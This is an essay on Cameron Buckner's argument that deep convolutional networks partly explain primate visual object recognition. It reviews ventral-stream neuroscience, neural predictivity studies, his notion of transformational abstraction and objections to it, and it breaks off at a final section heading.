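# Cameron Buckner on deep neural networks as models of biological vision and brains

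## The visual brain, convolutional networks and the match between them

Deep convolutional neural networks (DCNNs) are many-layered computer programs that learn to recognise objects in photographs. Their design draws on discoveries about the visual cortex of cats. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Cameron Buckner argues that these networks help explain how brains see, because DCNNs and the visual cortex of mammals share a general kind of mechanism that converts sensory input step by step into forms that depend less and less on incidental features of a particular view. The explanation is only partial, since a DCNN leaves out much of the brain's wiring and misclassifies some images that people recognise easily.

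Buckner is a professor of philosophy at the University of Florida, where he holds the Donald F. Cronin Chair in the Humanities. He has written on both animal minds and machine learning. His argument relies heavily on neuroscience, much of which predates the networks.

### The ventral stream

The ventral stream is a chain of visual areas that runs forward from the back of the primate brain along the occipital and temporal lobes. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) reviewed the evidence that the ventral stream supports object recognition. Damage to its last stage can leave an animal unable to tell complex objects apart, and artificially activating neurons there biases what a monkey reports having seen.

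The review concentrates on a single glance of less than 200 milliseconds. In that time a monkey or a person can identify an object whatever its position, size, pose or background. This is harder than it feels, because the same car produces very different patterns on the retina when seen from the front and from the side, while a car and a van seen from the same angle may produce rather similar ones. Researchers call changes in position, size, pose and background nuisance variation, because they alter the image without altering the identity of the object.

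Signals leave the retina, pass through a relay in the thalamus and reach the cortex at V1. From there they travel to V2, to V4 and finally to inferotemporal cortex (IT). Each area starts responding about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so that roughly 100 milliseconds after an image appears, activity specific to that image has spread through much of IT. Buckner gives a rough list of what neurons respond to along the way:

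- V1: contrast, and edges at a particular orientation
- V2: lines and borders
- V4: angles and colours
- posterior IT (also called TEO): shapes
- anterior IT (also called TE): figures and whole objects

A neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field that can affect its firing, also grows from one area to the next. In three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite, the average receptive field in IT was between 10 and 24.5 degrees across.

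The list simplifies the physiology, because most IT neurons respond to many different things, and only a few look as if they are dedicated to one kind of whole object, such as chairs or faces. One neuron that the review presents as typical responded strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, which had nothing obvious in common. Such a neuron is still tolerant, meaning that if it fires more for one object than for another, it tends to keep doing so when both objects move or change size, even though the absolute firing rates change. Information about identity is therefore spread across the population of neurons. A simple weighted sum of the spike counts of a few hundred IT neurons is enough to tell objects apart across moderate changes of position, size and background, and the same method works less well on neurons from earlier areas. DiCarlo and colleagues describe the process as a gradual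 "untangling" of the response patterns that belong to different objects, an image that Buckner later uses for philosophical purposes.

The cortex also has many connections running backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. DiCarlo and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that rapid recognition depends mostly on signals travelling forward. Any comparison with an ordinary DCNN relies on the same hypothesis, because the network's signals only travel forward.

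### From cat cortex to convolutional networks

The classic proposal about how neurons could achieve tolerance came from Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*. They shone spots, slits and edges of light on a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded from 303 single cells. (Buckner places these recordings in V1 and V2; the 1962 paper concerns the striate cortex, which is V1.)

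They classed 233 of the cells as simple. A simple cell's receptive field consists of side-by-side strips with straight boundaries. Light on an excitatory strip raises the cell's firing, and light on an inhibitory strip suppresses it. A bright slit is most effective when it exactly covers an excitatory strip, and turning the slit by more than about 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

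The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel named complex, also required a particular orientation but not an exact position. One of them responded to a narrow horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that share an orientation and have slightly staggered fields. An edge of the right orientation will excite at least one of these simple cells wherever it falls, which is enough to excite the complex cell.

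They also noticed that each stage of vision up to the simple cells demands a more specific stimulus than the last, whereas a complex cell is in one respect less selective than the cells that feed it. It responds, in their words, to "the abstraction which we call orientation" over a considerable area of the retina. They speculated that further steps of this kind might let a later cell respond to a form wherever it appeared. They called the wiring scheme tentative, and later work revised it.

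Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working program. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network with an input layer followed by three stages, each containing a layer of "S-cells" and then a layer of "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. All the S-cells in one sheet of a layer have the same pattern of input connections, shifted from place to place, so together they detect one feature across the whole image. A C-cell receives signals from a small group of neighbouring S-cells in one sheet and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does. If the feature moves a little, a different S-cell responds to it, and the C-cell still responds as before. The cells' receptive fields widen at each stage until the field of a single C-cell in the last layer covers the entire input.

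Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, in random positions and without labels. By the end, each digit activated its own C-cell in the final layer, even when he shifted, resized or somewhat distorted the digit. With all ten digits, the result was sensitive to the settings and to how he presented the patterns. He attributed this to having too few sheets of cells. He also acknowledged that physiologists had already found direct connections from the thalamus to complex cells, which contradicted the strict hierarchy, but he defended his design as a model of only the main flow of information.

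Modern DCNNs keep the alternation of S-cells and C-cells under other names. Four terms describe what they do.

*Convolution* searches for one feature everywhere in an image. The network lays a filter, a small grid of numbers (say three by three), over a patch of the image, multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats. If the filter has positive numbers in its left column and negative ones in its right, the sum is large wherever a bright area on the left meets a dark area on the right, so the recorded sums form a map of one type of vertical edge. This takes less computation than connecting every one of *n* outputs to every one of *m* inputs, which would require *m* × *n* connections. Filters that cover only *k* inputs require *k* × *n*, and *k* is often smaller than *m* by orders of magnitude.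 Because the filter is the same at every location, the network also does not have to learn the feature separately for each part of the image.

*Rectification* sets negative totals to zero and lets positive ones through, so that only a match sends a signal onward.

*Pooling* merges neighbouring outputs into a single number. The most common version, max-pooling, keeps the largest. If four neighbouring positions give 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the pooled value is 0.9, and it stays 0.9 if the edge shifts and the same four numbers appear in a different order. The next layer therefore receives only the edge's approximate position. Hubel and Wiesel attributed this tolerance of position to complex cells. Buckner also describes pooling over filters for different orientations, which would add tolerance of rotation.

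*Depth* is the number of layers in a network. The filters of a later stage work on the pooled maps of the stage before, so they can combine lines into corners and corners into shapes. Buckner's survey *Deep Learning* (2019) puts the depth of deep networks at 5 to 250 or more layers, compared with three or four in the typical network of the 1980s. In principle a shallow network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, so the advantage of depth is efficiency, because later layers reuse what earlier ones have computed.

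For about two decades after Neocognitron, nobody could train deep networks reliably. The usual method, backpropagation, measures the error in the network's answer to a labelled example and passes that error back through the layers, adjusting each connection on the way. In a deep network, the error signal tended to fade out or grow out of control before it reached the early layers. Buckner credits several developments with making deep networks trainable, including rectification, which replaced an older type of response function, and fast graphics processors. DCNNs returned to prominence after 2010.

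### Comparing a network with a monkey's brain

Similar designs are weak evidence that two systems work alike, so neuroscientists settled on a measure called neural predictivity. It measures how well a weighted sum of a network's unit activations predicts the recorded responses of neurons to images not used to choose the weights. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), with DiCarlo as senior author, made the measure famous in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*.

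The team made 5,760 images of three-dimensional objects from eight categories: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They varied position, size and pose widely and put each object on a randomly chosen natural scene, so the background gave no clue to the category. Two awake macaques saw each image for 100 milliseconds while implanted electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The team measured each site's response as its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

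Then they ran the same images through a network and built a "synthetic neuron" for each recording site. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for image $x$, the predicted response of site $s$ is

$$\hat{r}_s(x) = \sum_i w_{s,i}\, f_i(x)$$

The team fitted the weights $w_{s,i}$ by linear regression on one set of images, then tested the predictions on new images. A neuron's response varies even when the same image is repeated, and no model could predict that noise, so the team scored each site by the share of its *explainable* variance that the prediction captured. The score for a brain area is the median over its sites.

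They began with thousands of small networks of one to three layers and found that the ones that recognised objects better also predicted IT better. The correlation between accuracy and IT predictivity was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among 2,043 that a search procedure had optimised for recognition. The most telling comparison was with a further 1,876 networks optimised directly for predicting IT. The best networks from the recognition search predicted IT just as well as these, but the networks optimised for IT did not match the others at recognition.

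So the team searched for a larger network that was better at recognition, using a separate collection of images with different objects, categories and backgrounds. The resulting model had four layers and 1,250 outputs. On the original images, it was as accurate as a classifier applied to the IT recordings, whose accuracy in turn tracked that of humans. The model's top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model.

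The layers also corresponded to the brain areas. Each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before. The layer just below the top was the best match for V4, which comes earlier in the ventral stream, at 51.7 percent; both the top and the bottom layers did worse. The best comparison model, which was designed to resemble V2, reached 34.1 percent in V4.

Neuroscientists had reason to be impressed, because only two years earlier DiCarlo and colleagues had written that the field was still poor at predicting how an individual IT neuron would respond to a new image. Researchers had usually tuned a model to the neurons, or guessed which geometrical features the neurons encode and built those in. This model used neural data only in the final weighted sum. Everything below that came from a search for good object recognition that used no information about V4, yet a V4-like stage appeared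 in the right place.

The network and the cortex share more than information about an object's category. Any model that categorises well must carry such information, as IT does, and this alone might make the two correlate. Yamins and colleagues tested this possibility with an "ideal observer", an imaginary model that has the correct category labels. The labels predicted IT above chance but clearly less well than the network did, and they explained practically nothing in V4. The team attributes the additional similarity to the combination of a hierarchical architecture and pressure to perform.

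However, about half of the explainable variance at a typical IT site remained unexplained. The team argued that much of this remainder may not matter for recognition, because pairs of images that produced similar responses across the synthetic neurons also tended to produce similar responses across the real ones, with agreement close to the limit set by noise. But the synthetic responses had already been fitted to IT by regression, so the comparison is not a fully independent test.

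### Prediction and explanation

The ideal observer also gives a reason not to treat prediction as explanation. A list of correct labels predicts IT responses better than chance, but it is not a theory of how the cortex works, because it cannot take an image as input. The network does process images and predicts far better, but a higher score does not by itself make it an explanation. Regression can combine all 1,250 outputs in whatever proportions best fit a given site. A good fit therefore shows that the network contains the information in an accessible form, but not that any unit functions like a particular neuron or that the network gets from pixels to objects the way the brain does.

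Yamins and colleagues suggest that IT responds as it does because evolution and development selected for good recognition, and that V4 responds as it does because it has to supply IT. This addresses why the ventral stream has the properties it has, but Buckner wants to explain how it works, and he takes his standard from philosophers who study mechanisms. On the demanding version of that standard, the parts of the model have to correspond to real parts of the brain, those parts have to interact as the model depicts, and we should be able to use the model to predict what would happen if someone interfered with them. Filter and pooling units looked like good candidates for such parts until the 1962 account of simple and complex cells was revised. Buckner now needs to describe what DCNNs and the cortex have in common without matching them cell for cell, and to give a reason to think that this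 similarity is enough for one to explain the other.

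## What Buckner means by abstraction in a network

Buckner argues that DCNNs and the cortex share a way of abstracting. He reaches this view through a dispute among the British empiricists, philosophers who held that our ideas come from experience. Each side left a step unexplained, and he thinks one mechanism can explain both.

### Locke's triangle and Hume's magical faculty

In 1690 John Locke tried to explain how people who have encountered only particular triangles form the general idea of a triangle. That idea has to cover both equilateral and scalene triangles, although no triangle is both. Locke concluded that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley took him to mean a mental picture with contradictory properties and ridiculed it. Buckner thinks Locke raised a real question about how we can represent a category when we experience only examples whose features conflict.

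Berkeley and David Hume tried to do without abstract ideas. They held that when we reason about triangles in general, we think of a particular triangle, let it stand for the rest, and attend only to the features that matter. But this requires us to know already which features matter, and to recall examples varied enough to expose a false generalisation. Hume could not explain how suitable examples come to mind, and attributed it to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". The mention of doing without magic in Buckner's title refers to this faculty.

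Buckner takes his labels for these two views from the philosopher Christopher Gauker. Locke's view is abstraction as subtraction, because it leaves out whatever varies between examples. Berkeley and Hume's view is abstraction as representation, because one example represents the class. Mathematicians and logicians often use another notion, abstraction as invariance, where an abstract property is one that stays the same under every transformation of some kind. For example, the number of coins on a table is the same in whatever order you count them. This notion works well for numbers, but it is hard to apply to chairs because there is probably no feature shared by all chairs that makes them chairs.

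Buckner's own proposal, *transformational abstraction*, treats invariance as a matter of degree. A system abstracts in this sense when it converts sensory input, step by step, into formats that are more tolerant of nuisance variation. It has to place head-on and rear views of cats closer together than head-on views of a cat and a dog, even if the two head-on views are more alike as images, but it doesn't have to represent all cats identically.

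### Crumpled manifolds

The geometry behind this idea comes from DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*. About a million cells carry signals out of the eye. If we give each cell its own axis and plot its firing rate, one glimpse of a face is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Turning the face slightly moves the point slightly, so all possible views of the face form a continuous curved surface, called its manifold. A second face has its own manifold, and the two wind around each other like crumpled sheets of paper. When DiCarlo and Cox tested this with images of two modelled faces, 120 pixels square, mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting were enough to tangle the manifolds.

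A neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold can only draw a flat boundary, or hyperplane, through such a space. No flat boundary will separate every view of one face from every view of the other. However, the two manifolds never cross, so the retinal signal already contains the information needed to tell the faces apart, but in a form that a flat boundary can't use. The later stages of vision flatten and separate the manifolds until a flat boundary is enough. DiCarlo and colleagues stress that this process cannot create information about the object, only make it easier to read.

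Buckner applies the picture to whole categories. A *category manifold* is the region that all views of a category, such as chairs, occupy. A network learns a series of steps that pull these regions apart, and some of the steps have to be nonlinear. Suppose a linear step turns an input $x$ into $Ax$, and a weighted sum $w \cdot Ax$ then separates two categories. Since $w \cdot Ax = (A^{\top}w) \cdot x$, a weighted sum of the original input, with weights $A^{\top}w$, would have separated them without the step.

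A small example shows what a nonlinear step adds. Let $d$ be the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, which is +1 for dark to bright, −1 for bright to dark and 0 for no edge. To detect an edge of either kind, a system must separate +1 and −1 from 0, and no single cut-off on $d$ can do this. But the system can replace negative values with zero in both $d$ and $-d$, then keep the larger result. The three cases become 1, 1 and 0, and a cut-off at one half separates them.

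This also gives Buckner a way to defend Locke. The general idea of a triangle could be a region of such a space rather than a mental picture. It is "all" the triangles in that each has a point in the region, and "none" of them because the region is not a triangle with particular angles. Nobody could find this region by introspection, so Berkeley's failure to find such an idea in his own mind would prove little.

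Researchers can measure how untangled a format is. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes one method, which randomly divides objects into two classes and finds the largest number of objects that a hyperplane can still separate with high probability. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* lists several things that affect separability, including the number of neurons and the sizes and shapes of the manifolds. We can therefore know that a format is untangled, and that a simple readout will succeed, without yet knowing why. According to the 2025 paper *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, the reason is still unclear for the human visual cortex.

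### The definition, and an edge to try it on

Buckner defines abstraction comparatively. One format is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that a system must overcome to succeed at those tasks. The definition must mention success because a system that gave the same output for every image would tolerate all of this variation without recognising anything.

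A small example illustrates the filtering, rectification and pooling of a DCNN. The task is to detect a change from dark to bright in a strip of six pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. Filtering subtracts each pixel's value from that of its right-hand neighbour, which gives five differences. Rectification sets negative differences to zero. Pooling then takes the maximum over positions 1–3 and the maximum over positions 4–5.

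| Strip | Differences | Negatives set to zero | Two maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011111 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 001111 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 000111 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 000011 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| 110000 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| 111111 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

The edges 001111 and 000111 now have the same description, and the reverse edge 110000 has a different one. The procedure has also changed which strips resemble each other. As raw pixels, 011111 is closer to the blank strip 111111 (one pixel differs) than to 000111 (two differ). After pooling, 011111 and 000111 have the same description, and the blank strip has a different one.

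One layer tolerates only small shifts, since moving the edge one more step, to 000011, changes the output to (0, 1). A second pooling step that took the larger of the two numbers would give 1 for every dark-to-bright edge in the table and 0 for the other strips. By Buckner's definition, that format is more abstract than the first for this task. It might be useless for a different task, such as detecting edges in either direction, because the direction of the edge would then be nuisance variation and this filter would miss 110000.

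### Getting back to an example

Buckner's answer to Hume is that a system that can unfold a category manifold can also reverse the process. If the system keeps track of where an example lies within the manifold, it can run the transformations backward to recover a particular chair in a particular pose. Starting from other points in the region would give other chairs.

In the edge example, (1, 0) and the knowledge that the strip contained a single dark-to-bright edge leave three candidates, and pooling has discarded the information needed to choose between them. Buckner acknowledges this problem and describes two remedies. One is to add assumptions about what images are usually like, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast. The other is to train extra layers to generate plausible details. Networks of this sort have produced novel chairs, including intermediate forms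 between two existing designs. But if separately trained layers do the generating, then generating an example is not simply abstraction in reverse. Producing new examples also does not fully answer Hume, who wanted to know how the mind finds the one that will test a particular generalisation.

Buckner's best evidence that deep layers keep enough detail to go back from the abstract to the particular is a 2016 result from Hong and colleagues. They found that a simple readout could recover an object's position, size and pose more accurately from inferior temporal cortex (IT) than from earlier areas of the ventral stream. A network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern, with its top layers doing best. This is surprising if abstraction just means leaving things out. Buckner's explanation is that any property of an object, even its position, is easier to represent once the object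 itself has been represented. He sometimes says that deep layers contain "more information" about these properties. That can't be literally true if the image is the only source, but the information is more accessible in deep layers than in earlier ones.

A system can separate categories without discarding pose, because a space with many dimensions can represent both. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate this with five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space. Viewed from one direction, a given object's manifold is separate from the others. Viewed from another, the manifolds line up so that pose can be read off regardless of which object is present.

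Later work supports the finding but complicates it. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* also reports that information about location emerges in networks trained only to categorise. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to categorise computer-generated images of objects from 117 categories, some with objects in widely varying positions and others with less variation. The wider variation made position easier to read from the middle layers but harder from the last two. *Prune and distill* (2022) found that, in another network, information about several image features peaked early, while information about category rose late. So Buckner can rely on the claim that deep layers keep a good deal of nuisance information, but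 not on the claim that this information increases all the way to the output or for every feature.

Buckner locates nuisance information in an example's position within its category manifold. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, from June 2026, found orientation information from V1 through IT in macaques. However, the parts of IT that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects, and neither were the orientation-responsive units in the top layers of DCNNs. Some nuisance information may therefore be represented separately from the object.

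### What the account leaves out

Buckner does not claim that filtering and pooling can produce every abstract idea. His definition applies to number and logical validity, since recognising them means tolerating any rearrangement of the items counted or the things an argument is about. But pooling merges only nearby responses, and it is unclear how a network could get from that to tolerating all possible permutations. He suggests that a network might need additional components to formulate explicit hypotheses or express "all" and "some".

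Buckner thinks the mechanism extends beyond the senses. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, received board positions in symbolic form, and its DCNNs had to recognise patterns despite rotation, reflection and small shifts. The mechanism requires variation that can be mapped onto something like geometric dimensions.

Buckner's account is also about private representations. Many philosophers follow Gottlob Frege in treating concepts as public, with shared standards for using them correctly. *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Buckner 2023) uses the word "conceptions" for its more modest target. Two people can have different conceptions of the same category, and one person's conception can change. A category manifold might explain how a person sorts chairs, but it does not explain what would make the sorting incorrect.

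### Two objections

Max-pooling does the "leaving out" in Buckner's account, so it would be a problem for the account if networks could work without it. Buckner notes that researchers disagree about whether they can. He replies that some part of a biologically relevant network must combine responses as complex cells do, and that max-pooling is only one way to do this. The edge example supports this, since replacing the maximum with a sum leaves every output in the table unchanged. But the reply leaves him with a weaker, less specific claim, that networks need some nonlinear way of merging variants of a feature, rather than a claim about the pooling layers of a standard DCNN.

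The other objection goes back to Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations*. If we form the idea of a triangle by noticing that certain things are alike, we must notice that they are alike *in being triangular*, since everything is like everything else in some respect. But that presupposes the idea we were trying to explain. Explaining that respect by a further similarity raises the same question. A DCNN seems to face the problem too, if it learns by generalising over similar images.

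I think the regress is less of a problem for a network than for a conscious observer. Subtracting one pixel from the next doesn't require anyone to notice a respect in which things are similar, and training adjusts the filters according to the error in the output, without the network first grasping what the examples have in common. But the circularity can return through the labels, because someone who already had the category CHAIR labelled the training photographs. And we can use Buckner's definition to identify nuisance variation only once we have been given the task.

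Xie and colleagues weaken this version of the objection. They also trained networks to estimate only an object's distance, position or rotation. When the training images included many categories instead of one, the middle layers represented category better, although category was never the target. Some useful distinctions can evidently form without labels. But the researchers still chose the networks' target, and separating chair images from table images is not the same as representing a particular chair as the one that appeared before, or as one of two chairs. Buckner's account needs additional ideas from elsewhere to explain those abilities.

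### Is convolution an innate idea?

The designers of a DCNN build in the use of the same filter at every location, rather than leaving the network to learn it. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that this amounts to innate knowledge. Buckner replies that empiricists object to innate ideas, not to innate machinery. Locke and Hume both took faculties such as memory for granted. Hume's Copy Principle held that simple ideas first come from simple sensory impressions. Buckner revises it into a *Transformation Principle*: the mind's simple concepts or conceptions first come from systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions. "Domain-general" means that the transformations are not tailored in advance to one subject, such as faces or biological kinds.

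Convolution qualifies because it works on sounds and Go boards as well as on photographs. It does assume that neighbouring values are related. If we scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the images would contain as much information as before, but the filters would lose most of their advantage because neighbouring values would no longer be related. Buckner argues that this assumption is far weaker than an innate geometry and applies more widely. He is less comfortable with another of Marcus's examples, in which designers adjusted the size of the convolutional layers specifically for Go.

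## Which similarities let a network explain the brain

A network and a brain can be alike in some respects and very different in others, so Buckner has to decide which similarities an explanation needs. Most of his answer is in the closing section of *Empiricism without Magic*, which covers six candidates.

| Similarity | Example | Does Buckner require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels | Both classify a photograph as a chair | Yes, but different processes can produce the same label |
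| Same order of difficulty, same biases | Both learn the same categories slowly, and both group objects by shape rather than colour | Yes |
| Same features readable at matching stages | A weighted sum can recover the same property from V4 and from a middle layer | Yes |
| Same errors on each image | Both fail on the same photograph of a dog | No |
| Same wiring | Pooling units have the connections of complex cells | No |
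| Same abstract mechanism | Both alternate the same two kinds of operation | Yes, and the explanation depends on it |

### The argument in four premises

Buckner does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. A model explains a phenomenon by depicting the structure that makes the difference to it.
2. The phenomenon here is how mammals separate categories in natural viewing, not every judgement that people make about every image.
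3. The alternation of linear and nonlinear steps makes the difference.
4. DCNNs and mammalian cortex both alternate such steps.

The first premise is fairly standard among philosophers who study mechanisms. A model that copied every detail of the brain would be a simulation, and we would not learn from it which details mattered. These philosophers disagree about whether covering more cases makes a model explain better, or whether the level of detail is just the modeller's choice. But they agree that irrelevant detail adds nothing to an explanation, and Buckner relies on that point.

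Buckner supports the second premise with an analogy. Linguists' models of grammar do not predict the extra mistakes people make when short of oxygen. The brain needs oxygen to produce grammatical sentences, but nobody counts this omission against the models, because it lies outside what they are meant to explain. He suggests treating adversarial examples, the altered images that fool networks but not people, in the same way.

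The third premise comes from DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, who describe a family of "linear-nonlinear" models. The linear step makes a unit sensitive to a particular feature, and the nonlinear step makes its response tolerant of variation. Buckner supports the fourth premise by citing their judgement that such models account for many single-neuron responses in early visual, auditory and touch areas, although they are far from describing a circuit synapse by synapse. He accepts that the cortex might lack even this general structure, but thinks this unlikely.

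### Mechanism sketch or generic mechanism

Buckner needs an abstract similarity because the more concrete one, in how the cells are connected, failed. The filter and pooling units of a standard DCNN imitate the connections that Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962 for simple and complex cells. Buckner reports that later work confirmed the two kinds of response but showed that the proposed connections were wrong, because connection patterns vary continuously instead of falling into two types. The two kinds of response seem to arise from how these connections interact with the cells' firing thresholds.

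Buckner offers two ways to keep the explanation. The first is to call a DCNN a *mechanism sketch*, an explanation that names a system's working parts but leaves some unspecified. A DCNN would leave the connections of simple and complex cells unspecified. Researchers could fill these in later, though he doubts this would help explain how a whole animal categorises things.

The second is the philosopher Catherine Stinson's idea of a *generic mechanism*, an abstract kind of mechanism that two systems can share while differing in detail. Petrol and diesel engines, for example, both burn compressed fuel and air to drive a piston, so we can learn why a diesel engine has pistons by studying a petrol engine. But we would be wrong to infer that a diesel engine has spark plugs, because the two ignite their fuel differently.

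Buckner finds the second option more promising. Stinson describes network modellers as working towards an explanation from two sides. They try to reproduce important patterns of behaviour, and they use only biologically plausible parts. For Buckner, the two sides could meet at the level of abstraction of the linear-nonlinear family, which neuroscientists had proposed for their own reasons. Another reason to prefer this option, which he does not spell out, is that a sketch should become more accurate as we fill it in, but an actual DCNN includes pooling connections that the cortex doesn't seem to have.

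### Stinson, Cao and Yamins in the book

*From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* develops the idea by asking when we can infer something about a brain from a fact about a network. Stinson's answer is that if both belong to the same generic mechanism, a finding about the network that depends only on their shared structure should also hold for the brain. Matching behaviour is not enough, because the two systems might produce it differently. Researchers also want to learn new things about the brain, including in cases where nobody has compared the two systems' behaviour.

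Buckner acknowledges that it may be hard to say which mechanisms form genuine kinds, and how abstract those kinds should be. He suggests that *transform similarity*, a criterion from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, might work instead. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) builds on how neuroscientists already compare animals. Two monkeys do not have matching neurons, so anyone who pools data from both needs a way to map one brain onto the other. Cao and Yamins propose judging a network by the same standard.

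We can write the criterion roughly as follows. Let $F$ be the step that takes the network from one state to the next, let $G$ be the corresponding step in the brain, and let $\phi$ translate network states into brain states. For each relevant network state $m$, we want

$$\phi(F(m)) \approx G(\phi(m))$$

We should reach about the same brain state whether we run the network for a step and then translate its state into a brain state, or translate first and then let the brain run for a step. The translation must also be the kind that works between two brains. If a linear map can carry one monkey's IT responses onto another's, a network that needs a more complex map fails. This test is stricter than neural predictivity, which compares states at one stage and puts no condition on the steps between stages.

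The book draws on the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Lisa Miracchi. Piccinini holds that a network can reproduce just the aspects of the brain's organisation that give rise to an ability, without sharing the brain's other causal powers. Miracchi holds that even someone who thinks minds are essentially conscious can use networks to find physical features that help make mental activity possible, as long as a further model links those features to the mental activity.

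Buckner concedes that the linking models, whether Miracchi's or Cao and Yamins's, "remain to a large part unknown". He does not credit current networks with intelligence, rationality or consciousness. They lack bodies, developmental histories and social lives, and he calls them "at best, slivers of rational agents".

### Does the phenomenon suit the model too well?

The second premise lets Buckner set aside the comparisons on which networks do badly, so he needs to justify which comparisons he counts and which he excludes. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary from a 2024 discussion of the book, places his approach within Miracchi's framework and notes that success there depends on describing the target ability accurately.

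The evidence most difficult for Buckner to accommodate comes from *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018), which compared people, macaques and networks. How well they agree depends on whether we compare their errors by object or by image. Suppose a person and a network see the same four photographs of dogs. The person mistakes the first two for bears, and the network mistakes the last two. They agree perfectly when compared by object, since each mistakes dogs for bears half the time, but they disagree about every photograph.

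Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, review the results. Some DCNNs' object confusions were statistically indistinguishable from those of people and monkeys, but none of the networks fully matched the human pattern across individual images. In a footnote to his 2018 paper, Buckner notes that the monkeys' performance predicted the human image-by-image pattern better than the networks' did.

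This undermines his reason for excluding the finer comparison. He argued that judgements at the highest resolution would not generalise across species, individuals, or even to the same individual at another time. But if monkeys' performance predicts which images people find hard, some of the fine pattern is stable across at least two species, and the networks do not reproduce it. The oxygen analogy does not help much either, because nobody had altered these images to fool a network, so the errors are part of ordinary object recognition.

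Buckner can still reply that he wants to explain what mammals in general do, and that a model fitted to primates might do worse on other mammals. He says in the footnote that whether it would is an open question. The reply protects a general claim about mammals, but most of the neural evidence comes from macaques. It seems that a good explanation of primate vision should account for image-by-image errors, and a DCNN accounts for them only in part.

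### Is alternation what makes the difference?

If the details of a network's design mattered a lot, networks with different designs should differ in how well they predict the brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) tested nine DCNNs with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million adjustable parameters. They used brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. For each of the 1,891 possible pairs of images, they measured how much the response patterns in human IT differed, then checked how well the differences within each network predicted these differences.

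Storrs and colleagues reweighted the networks' features to fit the brain data and tested the result on new images and new people. All nine trained networks then did about equally well, explaining about 48 percent of the variance in the ranking of the differences. Neither depth nor accuracy at recognising objects predicted which network would do better. They concluded that the networks' similarities matter more than their differences.

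That result supports a generic mechanism, but it doesn't show that the alternation of linear and nonlinear steps is the feature that matters. The nine networks also share local filters, many layers and receptive fields that widen from layer to layer, and the study could not separate the contributions of these features. It also compared each network with an untrained copy, which has the same linear and nonlinear steps but random weights. Training raised the explained share of the explainable variance by 57 percent. Alternation is therefore not enough for the best available match, which also depends on what the network has learned to filter for.

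Networks without convolution help narrow down which similarities matter. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to relate even distant patches, so it doesn't depend on local filters as a DCNN does. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared hundreds of networks, including DCNNs, transformers and hybrids. Among the more accurate ones, architecture type did not explain differences in how well they predicted IT. Convolution may therefore be one of several ways to build a network that partly resembles the ventral stream. Since transformers also combine linear and nonlinear operations, the result fits Buckner's third premise, but it gives less support to his emphasis on filtering and pooling.

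The premise may now apply to too much. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, ask modellers to name the property of a network that is supposed to be the mechanism. One candidate is nonlinear transformation of the input. They point out that this must be true of the brain because it describes everything the brain does, so it doesn't explain what the brain computes or how.

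Buckner means something more specific, since his steps must make categories progressively easier to separate, which a lookup table that stored the right label for every image would not do. But the networks of the 1980s also applied nonlinear functions to weighted sums, and Buckner wants to say DCNNs abstract in a way those networks did not. So he has to build depth, and probably some form of learning, into the generic mechanism.

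Buckner has not said exactly which systems would then belong to it. In their review of *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann (2025) make a similar complaint about the book's wider theory of mental faculties. They argue that without a formal statement of the theory, researchers cannot easily derive predictions and test them.

### Do networks and cortex share it?

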